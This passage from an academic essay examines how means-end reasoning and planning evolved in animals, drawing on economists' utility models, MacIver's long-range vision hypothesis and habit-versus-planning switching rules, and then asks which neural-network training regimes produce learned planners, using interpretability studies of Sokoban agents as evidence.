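In general, Robalino and Robson let the number of rounds between arrivals grow as *n*^α, where *n* is the number of outcomes and a higher α means novelty arrives more slowly. With two choices at each step, they prove that sophisticated players who respond optimally to what they have learned take over the population if α is between 1 and 3. With *A* choices, the upper limit is *A*² − 1. The result holds even if naive players respond perfectly to any situation they have met before, and even if sophistication lowers a player's payoff by a small fixed amount in every game.

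Outside this range, sophisticated players are no longer assured of an advantage. If α is below 1, new outcomes arrive too fast for anyone to learn the others' preferences in time, so success depends on what each type does when it is ignorant. If α is above 3, naive players in the simplest game have already met most of the situations they face. They may then do as well as sophisticated players, and even a small drawback to sophistication could give naive players the advantage.

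The value of α describes what happens as the stock of outcomes grows without limit, so we can't measure it in a real habitat. But the reason for the range applies more generally. There are far fewer pairs than games, so an animal can learn all the parts of its problems long before it has met every combination. The same should be true of knowledge about stones, branches and water. This helps only when new situations consist of parts the animal can learn about.

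There is some evidence that people learn this way. In experiments with a simplified version of the game, Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson found that people learned their opponents' preferences over time but did not learn complete games.

### Vromen's objections

Vromen complains that Robson offers no evidence that our ancestors faced problems like those in his models. No one has shown that their survival depended on repeated choices between two gambles, or that animals with utility functions ever competed with automata whose responses were completely fixed. Vromen also thinks the bandit model is really about complexity, because no new option appears in it. These are good objections to treating the models as history, but they matter less if the aim is to find out which conditions would favour inherited wants.

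Vromen also thinks that Robson assumes much of what he wants to explain. Robson holds that preferences evolved before much intelligence did, on the grounds that the brain's reward centres are older than its enlarged frontal lobes. Yet the animals in his bandit model can keep an accurate running total over many trials. Vromen suggests a less demanding rule, under which an animal stays with a gamble if its last result was satisfying enough and otherwise switches.

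In the example of the two bushes, an animal that needed a utility of 2.5 to be satisfied would leave the steady bush after every visit, but stay at the risky one each time it got 9 berries. It would make two-thirds of its visits to the risky bush, which is the worse one, even though its utilities were exactly right. Vromen concludes that Robson has explained the advantage of intelligence rather than of utility functions. His logic is sound, although the great tits suggest that a small bird can keep some sort of tally. In any case, explaining how intelligence benefits an animal that already has wants is more useful for understanding the origin of means-end reasoning.

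Another difficulty is that Robson considers only two kinds of animal, those with fixed responses and those that can learn and choose without restriction. Vromen points to a third kind, which relies on many special-purpose mechanisms and is favoured by evolutionary psychologists and Gerd Gigerenzer's group. It can still behave flexibly, because different circumstances activate different mechanisms, and it may solve recurring problems faster and with fewer mistakes than an animal that works everything out afresh.

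Vromen accepts that a general ability might be better where there is massive novelty, so the disagreement is partly about how novel our ancestors' problems were. Robalino and Robson's result doesn't settle the disagreement, because their naive players learn whole situations one by one and lack mechanisms of this kind.

Robson's storage argument is weaker. Vromen questions why an animal with fixed responses would need a separate instruction for every pair of meals. A single inherited rule such as "eat the sweetest" would cover all 1,225 pairs. He also distinguishes the resources needed to encode a taste in the genes, to grow the brain tissue for it, and to use that tissue. A list of utilities may need little storage, but the animal has to compare options every time it chooses.

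Novelty is also a problem, because a food that has been around long enough for selection to give it a utility is no longer new. Robson and Robalino's foraging model avoids this problem because its foods are old and only their locations are new.

### A goal in the brain or behaviour that fits one

Robson also argues that a utility function is necessary for evolutionary success, but only "in a revealed preference sense". Economists infer revealed preferences from choices, so he has shown only that a successful animal must behave as if it had the right utility function. Vromen points out that behaviour entirely fixed by the genes could meet this condition. Robalino and Robson similarly say that the results of their own model would not change if both the naive and the sophisticated players were "zombies", the philosophers' term for beings that act like us but have no inner experience.

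Robson and Robalino have since taken the more definite position that utility is at least "substantive", meaning that it is neural activity that drives choices and not merely a description of them. They call utility "hedonic" if it is also pleasure. What drives a choice may differ from the pleasure that follows it. Psychologists report that people routinely overestimate how much they will enjoy what they choose, and Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, argue that this gap may itself solve an evolutionary design problem.

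But neural activity can drive a choice without representing a goal. Robson describes a 1999 experiment by Tremblay and Schultz on monkeys that preferred reward A to reward B, and B to reward C. Many of the neurons they recorded were more active when the monkeys saw a sign of B if the alternative was C than if it was A. These neurons responded to the better of the two rewards on offer.

Robson thinks relative signals like this suit a brain that can register only a limited number of levels. If an animal can tell only whether each of two options is above or below some threshold, it makes the fewest mistakes when half of all options exceed the threshold, choosing wrongly a quarter of the time. If only one in ten did, it would choose wrongly 41 per cent of the time. Such a signal helps an animal pick the better option but doesn't identify the outcome the animal is pursuing.

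An animal following Robson's rule of thumb doesn't need to represent a goal explicitly either. It keeps a running total for two bushes and stores nothing about what each one yields, so it would fail an outcome revaluation test, just as the model-free shorebird would. Its behaviour would still match the right utility function in every problem in the model.

The foraging model gives goals a larger role. In a mixed diet, the value of extra fruit depends on how many eggs the animal is getting. A change in one yield can therefore alter the value of several places at once, which favours storing yields separately from the current worth of each food. However, separate drives for different nutrients might work nearly as well, and the utility function stays fixed for life. The case for representing goals explicitly would be stronger if the animal's needs in the model changed as often as the places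 that could satisfy them.

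## Long-range vision on land and the trade-off between habit and planning

In the economists' models, deciding takes no time, but a real animal that stops to predict the results of its actions may be eaten before it finishes. Malcolm MacIver, a neuroscientist and engineer at Northwestern University, thinks planning was therefore of little use to fish, and that it became useful when some of their descendants began to see through air. These animals could then spot a predator or a meal from far enough away to compare several responses.

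Animals that can both plan and follow habits must settle many times a day whether a decision is worth thinking about.

### Eyes before legs

Water absorbs and scatters light so strongly that a bigger eye helps a fish very little. MacIver came to the subject by studying the black ghost knifefish, which hunts water fleas at night by generating electric currents. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Did Life Move to Land?* (2017), the knifefish searches about as much space as a fish that hunts the same prey by sight, though MacIver had expected it to search less. In 2009, he proposed that planning originated in animals he called the "Buena Vista Sensing Club", which could sense their surroundings far beyond the space they were about to move into.

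He tested part of this idea on fossils with the palaeontologist Lars Schmitz and other colleagues in *Massive increase in visual range preceded the origin of terrestrial vertebrates* (2017). They measured 59 skulls from before, during and after the move to land, which began about 385 million years ago. The average eye socket grew from 13 to 36 millimetres over some 12 million years, and the eyes moved from the sides of the head to the top.

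These changes came long before fins became limbs. MacIver told the palaeontologist John Long in The Conversation's *The eyes have it* that he had predicted the opposite order. He now thinks the animals hunted like crocodiles, lying in the water with their eyes above the surface, and that seeing prey on the bank helped drive the evolution of limbs. One group later returned to living entirely in water and its eye sockets shrank to about 14 millimetres, which a general trend towards bigger eyes wouldn't explain.

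Animals can see much farther on land than in water. Mugan and MacIver (2020) calculate in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* that an eye 10 millimetres across can see a black disc 30 centimetres wide from 7.2 metres away in coastal water and from 480 metres away in air in daylight. Tripling the eye's diameter adds half a metre in water and almost 600 metres in air. These are upper limits, since most animals are harder to see than a black disc. An animal that sees 100 times farther in every direction can monitor 100³, or a million, times as much space. Northwestern University's *Vision, Not Limbs, Led Fish Onto Land 385 Million Years Ago* (2017) gives the same figure for the combined effect of larger eyes and clear air.

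Skulls are good evidence about eyes but not about planning. MacIver acknowledges in Earth Magazine's *Evolution of eyes, not limbs, led fish onto land* that effects on hunting and brain development are hard to quantify from fossils. The neuroscientist Barbara Finlay doubts that the ability to plan arose only with vision, and points out that salmon use smell to migrate upstream. Brains also seem to have changed more slowly than eyes. *Evolution of behavioural control from chordates to primates* describes an old arrangement in which the forebrain combines a need such as hunger with the sight of food, then activates a ready-made circuit for approaching it. This arrangement appears to have lasted beyond the move to land, so long-range vision may have made planning worthwhile well before any animal could plan.

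### A chase on a grid

To test whether seeing farther makes planning more useful, Mugan and MacIver simulated prey trying to cross a 15-by-15 grid to safety, at least 14 moves away. The prey moves one cell at a time, and the predator is on average one and a half times as fast. The predator doesn't know where the prey is going. It heads for the prey three-quarters of the time and otherwise moves mostly at random.

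The planning prey has a perfect map and an accurate model of how the predator moves. Before each move, it goes through the following steps:

1. It notes where the predator is. If the predator is out of sight, the prey picks a location from a running estimate of where it might have gone.
2. It imagines making a move, the predator's response, its own next move, and so on until the imagined chase ends.
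3. It uses the result to update the value of the moves it imagined, then imagines another chase, trying promising moves more often.
4. After imagining a set number of states, between 1 and 5,000, it makes a real move, usually the one with the highest value.

This method is Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs such as AlphaZero also use. Four options at each step produce 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences of six moves, so even 5,000 states cover only about six moves ahead in full.

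The habitual prey replays whole routes that have taken planning prey to safety. If it can see the predator at the start, it chooses among routes that worked against a predator in that position. It increasingly favours those that keep working, but it never changes course after setting out. This is more rigid than an ordinary habit, in which each new situation can trigger a different learned response.

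In the first simulation, the grid was empty and the prey could see between one and five cells ahead. Prey that imagined only 100 states survived about equally often at every visual range, but prey that imagined 1,000 or more did better when they could see farther. But habitual prey did about as well as the best planners at every range. Nearly all successful routes followed the edge of the grid, so planning helped prey discover a good route, but they didn't need to plan to follow it.

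In the second simulation, Mugan and MacIver let the prey see any distance unless an obstacle blocked its view. They added obstacles at ten levels of clutter, with 20 random layouts for each level. They measured clutter by its entropy, −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of cells that are blocked. The table gives the approximate share of blocked cells, calculated from this formula.

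| Setting | Entropy | Cells blocked | Successful routes | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0 to 0.3 | Up to 5% | Much alike | No significant difference between planning and habit |
| Patchy | 0.4 to 0.6 | 8–15% | Varied | Much higher with planning (*p* < 0.0001) |
| Dense | 0.7 to 0.9 | 19–32% | Much alike | No significant difference between planning and habit |

Prey that planned also survived more often in the patchy grids than in the open or dense ones, and imagining more states helped them most in the patchy grids.

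### Why patches favour planning

In an open grid, the best route is nearly always along the edge. A dense grid has few possible routes. A patchy grid has open areas next to sheltered ones, and the best route depends on what the predator does next. The planning prey hid behind obstacles, moving back and forth to stay out of sight, and sometimes lured the predator to one side before escaping round the other.

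Suppose the prey has to pass three thickets, and the predator is equally likely to come round either side of each. Prey that chose all three sides before setting out would get past with a probability of 1/8, while prey that watched the predator and went the other way would always get past. But a simple reflex to run away would work just as well. Planning is better only in situations such as when running away leads to a dead end, or when the prey should first approach the predator to draw it aside.

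Mugan and MacIver's comparison can't separate these two advantages, because their habitual prey couldn't react to the predator after setting out. They chose this design so that both kinds of prey would start with the same knowledge. It would be useful to add a third kind that learns by trial and error which move is best for each combination of its own position and the predator's. On an empty grid there are 225 × 224 = 50,400 combinations, with up to four moves in each. Simulated prey could learn them all by dying repeatedly, but a real animal can't learn from being eaten. Dennett's argument for testing actions in the head therefore applies fully, unless an inherited reflex would be enough.

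The benefit of planning in patchy grids also depended on long-range vision. When Mugan and MacIver limited the prey's view to five cells or fewer in the grids with the most varied routes, planners did no better than prey that acted from habit and could see across the whole grid. The predator was often out of sight, so the planners based their moves on an average of its possible positions and made fatal mistakes.

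To relate the grids to real habitats, they compared the pattern of gaps in each with the pattern of vegetation seen from above. Planning had a clear advantage in grids that resembled land, but not in those that resembled reefs, salt marshes or thinly planted seabeds. The grids that favoured planning were most like a mixture of open and wooded ground, such as the Okavango Delta in Botswana. This comparison assumes that animals can see across the gaps, but in a savanna, grass may block the view of an animal shorter than it.

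How the predator is modeled matters too. Mugan and MacIver's predator doesn't plan, because simulating two planners would have taken too much computing power. Mugan and MacIver expect that this didn't affect their main findings. But hugging the edge of an open grid works partly because the predator never learns to expect it. If it learned, it could wait at the edge, and habitual prey would do much worse. On the other hand, the simulation may exaggerate how well planners would do, because real prey don't have an exact model of their predators.

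A more basic limitation is that planning takes the prey no time. The predator waits while the prey imagines up to 5,000 states. The simulations therefore test whether seeing farther provides useful information, but not whether it gives an animal enough time to use that information.

The prey also does not need to plan before every move. Mugan and MacIver tested prey that followed habits in parts of the grid with few connections to other cells and planned when entering or crossing well-connected ones. These prey survived about as often as prey that planned throughout. An animal using this strategy would need some way to tell when to switch.

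### Trusting the more certain system

Neuroscientists had already proposed rules for switching between habit and planning. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that a model-based system, for planning, competes for control with a model-free one, for habits. Each system estimates how likely an action is to lead to reward, and how uncertain that estimate is, measured as variance. The less uncertain estimate guides choice.

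Early in training, the model-based system's value estimates are more certain because it makes better use of limited experience. Once a rat finds food in a tray, the system can immediately raise the value of every action that leads there. The model-free system passes the value back one step at a time over repeated trials, as in Lind's model of the ravens.

With practice, the stored values become reliable, and errors in searching start to matter. Suppose that after long training, the model-based system has a variance of 0.010 for an action one step from food, each extra step of search adds 0.005, and the model-free system has a variance of 0.012 for every action. The model-based system will control the last step, entering the food tray. The model-free system will control the step before it, pressing the lever, because the model-based variance there is 0.015.

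This could explain why overtrained rats may keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want but go to the tray less often. It could also explain why rats choosing between two actions and two foods remain sensitive to devaluation. Their experience is spread over more possibilities, and both systems gradually discount old experience because the world may have changed. The model-free system needs more data, so its estimates always remain too uncertain for it to take over.

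Daw and colleagues also offer a new explanation of why rats often have to taste a food again before its new value affects their choices. They suggest that tasting the food makes the model-based system's estimates more certain, which helps that system control behavior. If they are right, rats with damage to the model-free system shouldn't need to taste the food again.

Their rule compares only the accuracy of the two systems, so it could favour habits even if searching were instantaneous. They mention that an animal might also weigh the time and energy needed for further search, but leave this out of their simulations.

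### What a pause is worth

In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) assume that planning always finds an action's true value but is slow. In their model, an animal should plan only if it expects to gain more reward by knowing the true value than it would lose by waiting.

Knowing an action's true value is useful only if it changes the animal's choice. If the action doesn't look like the best one, the animal gains when the true value *x* turns out to be higher than the value of the best-looking option, and the gain is the difference. If the action does look best, the animal gains when *x* turns out to be lower than the value of the second-best option. The expected gain is the average over all possible values of *x*, weighted by how likely the habit system considers each one. The animal should plan if

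expected gain > *R* × *t*,

where *R* is the average reward it has recently been getting per second and *t* is the number of seconds planning takes.

Imagine a duiker at a fork in a path. It knows from long experience that the left path is worth 8 berries. Its habit system rates the right path at 2 or 10 berries, with equal probability, for an average of 6. If it follows habit, it will go left. If it stops to work out the true value of the right path, half the time it will find that the value is 10, go right and gain 2 berries. The other half of the time it will go left anyway and gain nothing. The expected gain is therefore 0.5 × 2 = 1 berry.

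If the duiker has been getting 0.1 berries a second and needs 5 seconds to think, it gives up 0.5 berries by waiting, so it should think. In a rich season, when it gets 0.3 berries a second, it would give up 1.5 and should go left at once. If it had learned that the right path was always worth between 5 and 7 berries, thinking would gain it nothing, because no answer could change its choice. If both paths offered ten times as much food and its average reward stayed the same, thinking would gain it 10 berries, and it would give up no more by waiting than before.

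The visual-range hypothesis adds a limit on *t*. If the duiker first saw a leopard 7.2 metres away, which is the range for a small eye in coastal water, a leopard walking at 2 metres a second would arrive in 3.6 seconds, while the duiker was still thinking. At 480 metres, the duiker would have four minutes. Keramati and colleagues count only lost reward as the loss from delay, but we could treat death as a very large loss. Seeing farther then greatly reduces the expected loss from a pause, although it doesn't make the answer any more useful. Planning is useful only if the duiker also has options whose values it doesn't already know, as in the patchy grids.

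Keramati and colleagues simulated a rat pressing a lever for food. After 40 training trials, the expected gain from planning was still greater than the reward lost to the delay, so the rat pressed less as soon as the food lost its value. After 240 trials, it was pressing out of habit and kept pressing even though the food had lost its value. As the unrewarded test continued, its average reward fell, so it lost less by taking time to plan, and it eventually started planning again.

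Keramati and colleagues' rule leads to different predictions from Daw and colleagues' when a rat can choose between two rewards. Under Keramati and colleagues' rule, the rat will keep planning if the rewards are about equally attractive, because a small error could lead it to the wrong one, but will form a habit if one reward is clearly better. Under Daw and colleagues' rule, how the rewards compare makes no difference. Experimenters could test this by training some rats with two equally attractive foods and others with one good food and one poor one, then devaluing the food they chose more often.

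The time-based rule also partly fits people's reaction times. People choose more slowly when they have more options, but this effect disappears with practice, as it does in the model. However, the model's thinking time rises in proportion to the number of options, whereas people's reaction time rises with the logarithm of that number, perhaps because people do not evaluate every option separately.

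A more serious problem for means-end reasoning is that the habit system determines when the animal plans. If the duiker sees from a hilltop that a flood has covered the left path, its stored values don't change, because it hasn't taken the path since, so the rule would give it no new reason to plan. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with people who receive verbal instructions. The rule works better for entirely unfamiliar actions, because the habit system's estimates of their value are very uncertain, which makes the expected gain from planning high. But the model assumes that the animal can know an action's true value, and this is least likely when the action is unfamiliar.

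Recent research on people looks more closely at how habits and goals interact. *Understanding mechanisms of voluntary engagement of mental effort using active inference* (2026) reports simulations in which strong habits that conflicted with the task produced quick but inaccurate responses when motivation was low, but reduced speed and accuracy only slightly when it was high. This is roughly what we would expect if people think harder when more is at stake. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) trained 60 people in habitual action sequences while also requiring goal-directed actions that sometimes matched the habit and sometimes conflicted with it. This design lets researchers measure both influences at once instead of assuming that one system takes over.

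A good switching rule helps explain how planning could have evolved. If the duiker gains a net 0.5 berries each time it rightly stops to think, and does so ten times a day, selection could favour a planning system that used up to 5 berries' worth of energy a day. In a habitat where thinking was worthwhile only once a day, the limit would be 0.5 berries' worth.

### Animals that don't fit

If long-range vision on land made planning worthwhile, most good planners should live on land and see well. Many reptiles meet both conditions, but there is little evidence that they plan. Mugan and MacIver suggest that researchers may not have looked hard enough, or that many reptiles are too close to the ground to see over grass and shrubs. Their preferred explanation is that cold-blooded animals can't compute fast enough. Warmth speeds up nerves. A swordfish's eyes, for example, can distinguish about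 5 flashes a second at 10°C and more than 40 at 20°C. This explanation is plausible, but it means that good vision in the right habitat isn't enough for planning to evolve.

Long-range vision may not be necessary for planning either. Jumping spiders, which have unusually sharp eyes for invertebrates, seem to plan their approach to other spiders, but their prey usually stays still. Octopuses and their relatives have even sharper eyes but live in water, where they can't see far, and nobody has measured how well they plan. Mugan and MacIver suggest that camouflage might favour planning at close range, because an animal that changes position may also have to change the pattern on its skin. A male cuttlefish courting a female can show her a male pattern on one side of its body while showing a rival a female pattern on the other.

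Some fish also do more than react. Groupers, for example, hunt cooperatively with moray eels, which Mugan and MacIver consider a rare exception. The bumblebees that moved a ball under an out-of-reach flower are harder to reconcile with their account, because insects generally have poor eyesight and nothing was chasing the bees. If the bees planned this, planning can evolve without distant views or a patchy habitat.

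Mugan and MacIver think planning probably began in situations that changed more slowly, such as when an early mammal used smell to find its way to an insect nest or avoid a predator's den. The mammal could plan a route, practise it and then follow it by habit. In their view, long-range vision later favoured a more demanding kind of planning, in which the animal has to keep revising its plan because its opponent keeps moving. Long-range vision on land may therefore explain little about how planning began, even if the hypothesis is right that it made planning faster and more flexible.

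### A single goal

The simulated prey's only goal is to reach a safe place that never moves. It meets part of the definition of means-end reasoning, because it can use its map and its knowledge of the predator to choose moves that have never worked before in that situation. But it never has to use the map to find water or a mate. A planning system built only for escape would do just as well, so representing goals explicitly would give the prey no advantage in the simulation.

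In the models of switching, the value of a food can change, and the planning systems respond at once. However, these models assume that the animal already has a planning system and address only when to use it.

Mugan and MacIver suggest that route planning evolved first, and that evolution later adapted the same circuits for other uses, such as making tools and handling social relationships. This fits Papineau's guess that reasoning began with reasoning about space. Their suggestion doesn't explain what made the circuits available for those other uses, since an animal could have had an excellent system for escaping predators and still found food by habit.

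It could help to run a version of the simulation in which the prey need water, food and shelter at different times, with a predator always nearby. Some prey would have one map and one planning system for every goal, while others would have a separate map and system for each. If the layout never changed, both kinds might do equally well. If fallen trees often blocked the paths, prey with a shared map should do better because, like Schulz's antelope, they would have only one fact to update each time a path was blocked.

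## Which training regimes reproduce these conditions

Researchers can choose nearly all the conditions under which a neural network learns, whereas they cannot rerun the evolution of mammals with fewer predators or more goals. The tasks, goals, feedback and limits they choose make up the training regime. A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its responses, to improve its score. Like natural selection in the economists' principal-agent account, the algorithm shapes a system that must then choose its own actions. If the accounts of animal reasoning are right, some regimes should produce means-end reasoning and others only habits.

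### Five conditions a designer can vary

Imagine an agent that cooks in a simulated kitchen and gets a reward for each finished dish. Each attempt, from start to finish, is an episode. The designer can create any of the conditions that the accounts name:

- Options are new if episodes include kitchens or tools the agent has never met, such as a pressure cooker.
- Goals change if each episode specifies a different dish.
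- Trial and error is costly if the agent can make mistakes that it can't undo within the episode, such as burning the only egg.
- Storage is limited if the network has too few weights to hold a separate response for every situation, as Schulz's efficiency argument requires.
- Time is limited if the network can do only a little computation before each action, or loses reward by waiting.

The first four should favour planning. A tight time limit should favour habits, though a looser one gives the agent a reason to learn when thinking is worthwhile.

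Giving an agent new options takes more than adding environments. A thousand kitchens that differ only in their wallpaper give it nothing new to do. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) points out that designers mostly measure variety by task descriptions or subject areas, which may not match the variety of abilities an agent learns.

The table applies the first four conditions to five common regimes. The entries are inferences from how each regime works, not measurements, and the last column is the most speculative. The table leaves out time because designers can limit it in any of the five.

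| Training regime | New options | Changing goals | Mistakes the agent can't undo | Pressure on storage | What might be enough to do well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed task, such as a single maze | No | No | Avoidable after enough repetition | Low | A memorised routine |
| Varied levels with one goal | Yes | No | Serious, if the task allows them | High if there are many levels | A planner with its goal built in |
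| Many stated goals, such as a new destination each episode | Only if layouts or tools vary | Yes | Depends on the task | High, because each goal adds responses | Shared knowledge and a separate goal |
| Learning to learn across tasks | Yes | Yes, but the agent may have to infer them from reward | Less serious on early attempts | High | A quick way of finding out what works |
| Text pretraining, then reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes, stated in words | Depends on the task | High, given the amount of text | Human knowledge applied to the stated goal |

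In learning to learn, the agent gets several attempts at each unfamiliar task, and training rewards it for improving from one attempt to the next. *MAGE* (2026) trains language-model agents this way, giving them a record of their earlier attempts and their reflections on those attempts. The options are new and the goals change, but an agent with enough attempts could succeed by efficient trial and error, so these two conditions favour means-end reasoning much more strongly when early mistakes are also heavily penalised.

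### When training should produce a planner

A training algorithm can work out good responses in advance or produce a network that works them out as it acts. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when training would produce such a network. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. The training algorithm is itself an optimiser, so they call a trained network that does this a "mesa-optimizer", from the Greek for "below". A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for anything.

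A mesa-optimiser resembles a means-end reasoner, except that its objective could be fixed for good, unlike an explicit goal representation.

Hubinger and colleagues expect learned optimisation mainly where situations are diverse. In their simplified model, a world contains *N* kinds of situation, each requiring completely different behaviour. The training algorithm can supply *P* bits of optimisation, where one bit halves the set of behaviours still under consideration. It spends *f*(*x*) bits on building a planner that can supply *x* bits of its own in any situation, and divides the rest equally among the *N* situations. Each situation then gets a total of

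(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*,

and training should settle on the *x* that makes this largest.

For example, let *P* be 10,000 and *f*(*x*) be *x*². With 20 kinds of situation, the best *x* is 10. Each situation gets 495 bits from training and 10 from the planner, so the network relies almost entirely on ready-made responses. With 200 kinds, the best *x* is 100, and training should put everything into the planner. Each situation then gets 100 bits, compared with 50 if training had prepared every response separately.

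Assuming that situations have nothing in common often overstates the benefit of planning. A rule such as "never push a box into a corner" helps in thousands of different puzzles, so the training algorithm can supply it once for all of them. The benefit of planning should depend on how many situations such rules don't cover.

Their second argument is close to Schulz's. Training tends to favour simpler networks, and a general method for solving mazes may be simpler than a list of every turn in one long maze. If so, training on even a single fixed task could produce a planner, contrary to the first row of the table.

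Other features affect whether training can produce a planner. A network needs enough capacity to represent one, and memory that lasts from one step to the next gives it longer to compute. A penalty on computing time should discourage planning, because it favours responses learned in advance over those worked out when needed. Training and evolution both proceed by small improvements, so either may never produce a planner if a partial one is no better than none.

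Hubinger and colleagues offered these considerations as theory, and expected mesa-optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. The best evidence that training can produce a mesa-optimiser came from a network that already existed.

### Learning to plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player can't pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner that isn't a target is stuck and the level is lost. The game has new layouts and allows irreversible mistakes, but the goal is always the same.

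Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network to play Sokoban using only rewards. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and lost 1 for each box it took off a target and 0.01 for every step. They gave it no rules of the game and no planning procedure. Its three layers ran three times before each move, and it carried its internal state over to the next move. After a billion steps of training on 900,000 levels, it solved 99 per cent of levels it had never seen.

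The researchers defined planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to generalise to new layouts, learn from fairly little data and perform better with more time to compute. When they made the network wait a few steps before its first move, it solved about 5 per cent more levels of medium difficulty. When trained on levels with four boxes and tested on levels with seven, it lost only 3.5 per cent of its performance.

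They also varied the number of training levels. With 10,000 levels, the network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. For a smaller version of the network, the gap was 33.5 points. With only 1,000 levels, both networks did worse even on the training levels, probably because the smaller set had fewer easy levels for them to start with.

These results suggest that limited storage matters less than new options. A typical solution takes 30 moves in four possible directions, or 60 bits, so the solutions to 900,000 levels take 54 million bits. A later copy of the larger network has 1.29 million weights, which hold about 41 million bits at 32 bits each, so it couldn't have memorised all those solutions. But the solutions to 10,000 levels take only 600,000 bits, which would have fitted easily, and the network still learned something that worked on new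 levels when trained on that many. The smaller network had less storage and generalised worse, but it also did about a third as much computation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of storage.

The network's design also helped. The network applies the same weights at every square, and its internal state has the same layout as the board, so what it learns about pushing a box in one place applies everywhere. A network without this layout solved only 74 per cent of new levels.

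### Looking for the plan inside the network

Elaborate rules of thumb might have produced all this behaviour. To find out, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on a network of the same design. The probes were simple classifiers whose input was the network's internal activity at one square of the board. One predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than similar classifiers given only the board.

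When the researchers drew these predictions as arrows, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. If a route turned out to be blocked, the network often replaced it with a longer one or sent the box to a different target.

A network could carry this information without using it, so Bush and colleagues also changed the predictions. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's internal activity so that it marked the short route as unused and pointed towards the long one. Altering the final layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8 per cent of trials and push a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent, so the predictions helped to control what the agent did.

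The arrows became readable at about the point in training when the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) also reports that planning emerged gradually in networks trained in more open-ended environments. If even a rough plan improves play, small improvements can lead to a planner, so there is less reason to worry that training could never produce one.

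Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on harder, standard levels. Their probe predicted more than 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps in advance. The agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although each step lost it 0.1 points. Its plan grew by about 2.0 squares per step while it circled, compared with 1.4 at similar points in other episodes. Making the agent pause for six steps at the start of a level removed about three-quarters of the early circles, as one would expect if it had been circling to gain time to plan.

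Circling can be worth the lost points. Suppose the agent will either solve a level in 30 steps or make it unsolvable and wander until the 120-step limit. Failure loses it the 10-point bonus and about 9 points in step penalties, or about 19 points in total. Six steps of circling lose it 0.6 points, so they are worthwhile if they raise its chance of success by more than about 3 percentage points. Keramati and colleagues' rule for when a rat should stop and plan involves the same trade-off. *Looped Actor* (2026) tests networks that can repeat part of their computation before acting and then halt, which gives researchers a more direct way to study thinking time.

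A later study by some of the same researchers, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), identified much of the mechanism. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of activity matching the board, and the researchers found that 59 of them held planned movements. When they erased what these 59 had carried over from the previous step, the success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent.

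They also found weights that extended a route by one square in the direction of a push, and others that turned it. These weights hold part of a model of the game, because they record where a box will go if the agent pushes it. Walls and other obstacles send a negative signal back along a route, which can remove the whole route. Where two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The researchers got an agent trained on 10-by-10 levels to solve a 40-by-40 level by strengthening the weights that extend routes.

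Whether this counts as search depends on how much comparison the definition requires. The 2024 study found no sign that the network calculated a value for each complete plan, and concluded with low confidence that it did not search in that sense. The 2025 study treated the competition between routes as a form of evaluation and concluded that the network was a mesa-optimiser. The network does seem to consider alternatives and reject bad ones, but the strength of a route doesn't reflect the step penalty. Shorter routes usually win because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make the agent choose a longer route.

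Playing from memory is a harder test of prediction than playing with the board in view. In *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026), a trained agent completed one hard Sokoban level in 17 moves after seeing only the starting position. The paper presents this as a selected success, so the example shows that an agent can play this way, but not how often it succeeds.

### A planner with its goal built in

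The Sokoban network holds information about targets separately from its planned movements. Eight of its channels mark objects, mostly targets, and it builds its routes backwards from the targets. If a target is in a different place, the network makes a different plan.

But the position of a target is a fact about the board, like the location of water on an antelope's mental map. Nobody has found a separate state that represents the goal of getting boxes onto targets. That goal seems to lie in the weights that start routes at boxes and targets and join them. The network can pursue this goal in a vast number of layouts, but it has no input for specifying a different one.

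The network might still set smaller goals for itself and represent them separately, such as "this box on that target", since it can change which target a box is heading for. The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues offers little evidence for this. Changing the activity that predicted the next target had the intended effect on the agent's action in only 4.6 per cent of cases, compared with 49.3 per cent for activity that predicted the directions of boxes. The network may represent the route without a separate representation of its end, although the probe for targets was also less accurate and may have missed such a representation.

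The agent would fail an outcome revaluation test, which rats pass, even if it can plan 50 steps ahead. After training, its reward isn't an input, so making a finished level worthless would not change its behavior until further training changed the weights.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) suggests another standard, which is that goals should combine with new knowledge and with one another. In its example, a rat wants a big piece of cheese and two small ones that lie on opposite sides of its path. It knows how to collect the big piece together with either small one. If it averages the two routes, it walks straight to the big piece and misses both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals first and then work out a route. The Sokoban network can't combine "finish the level" with "stay out of the left half" in this way, because it has no way to receive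 the second goal.

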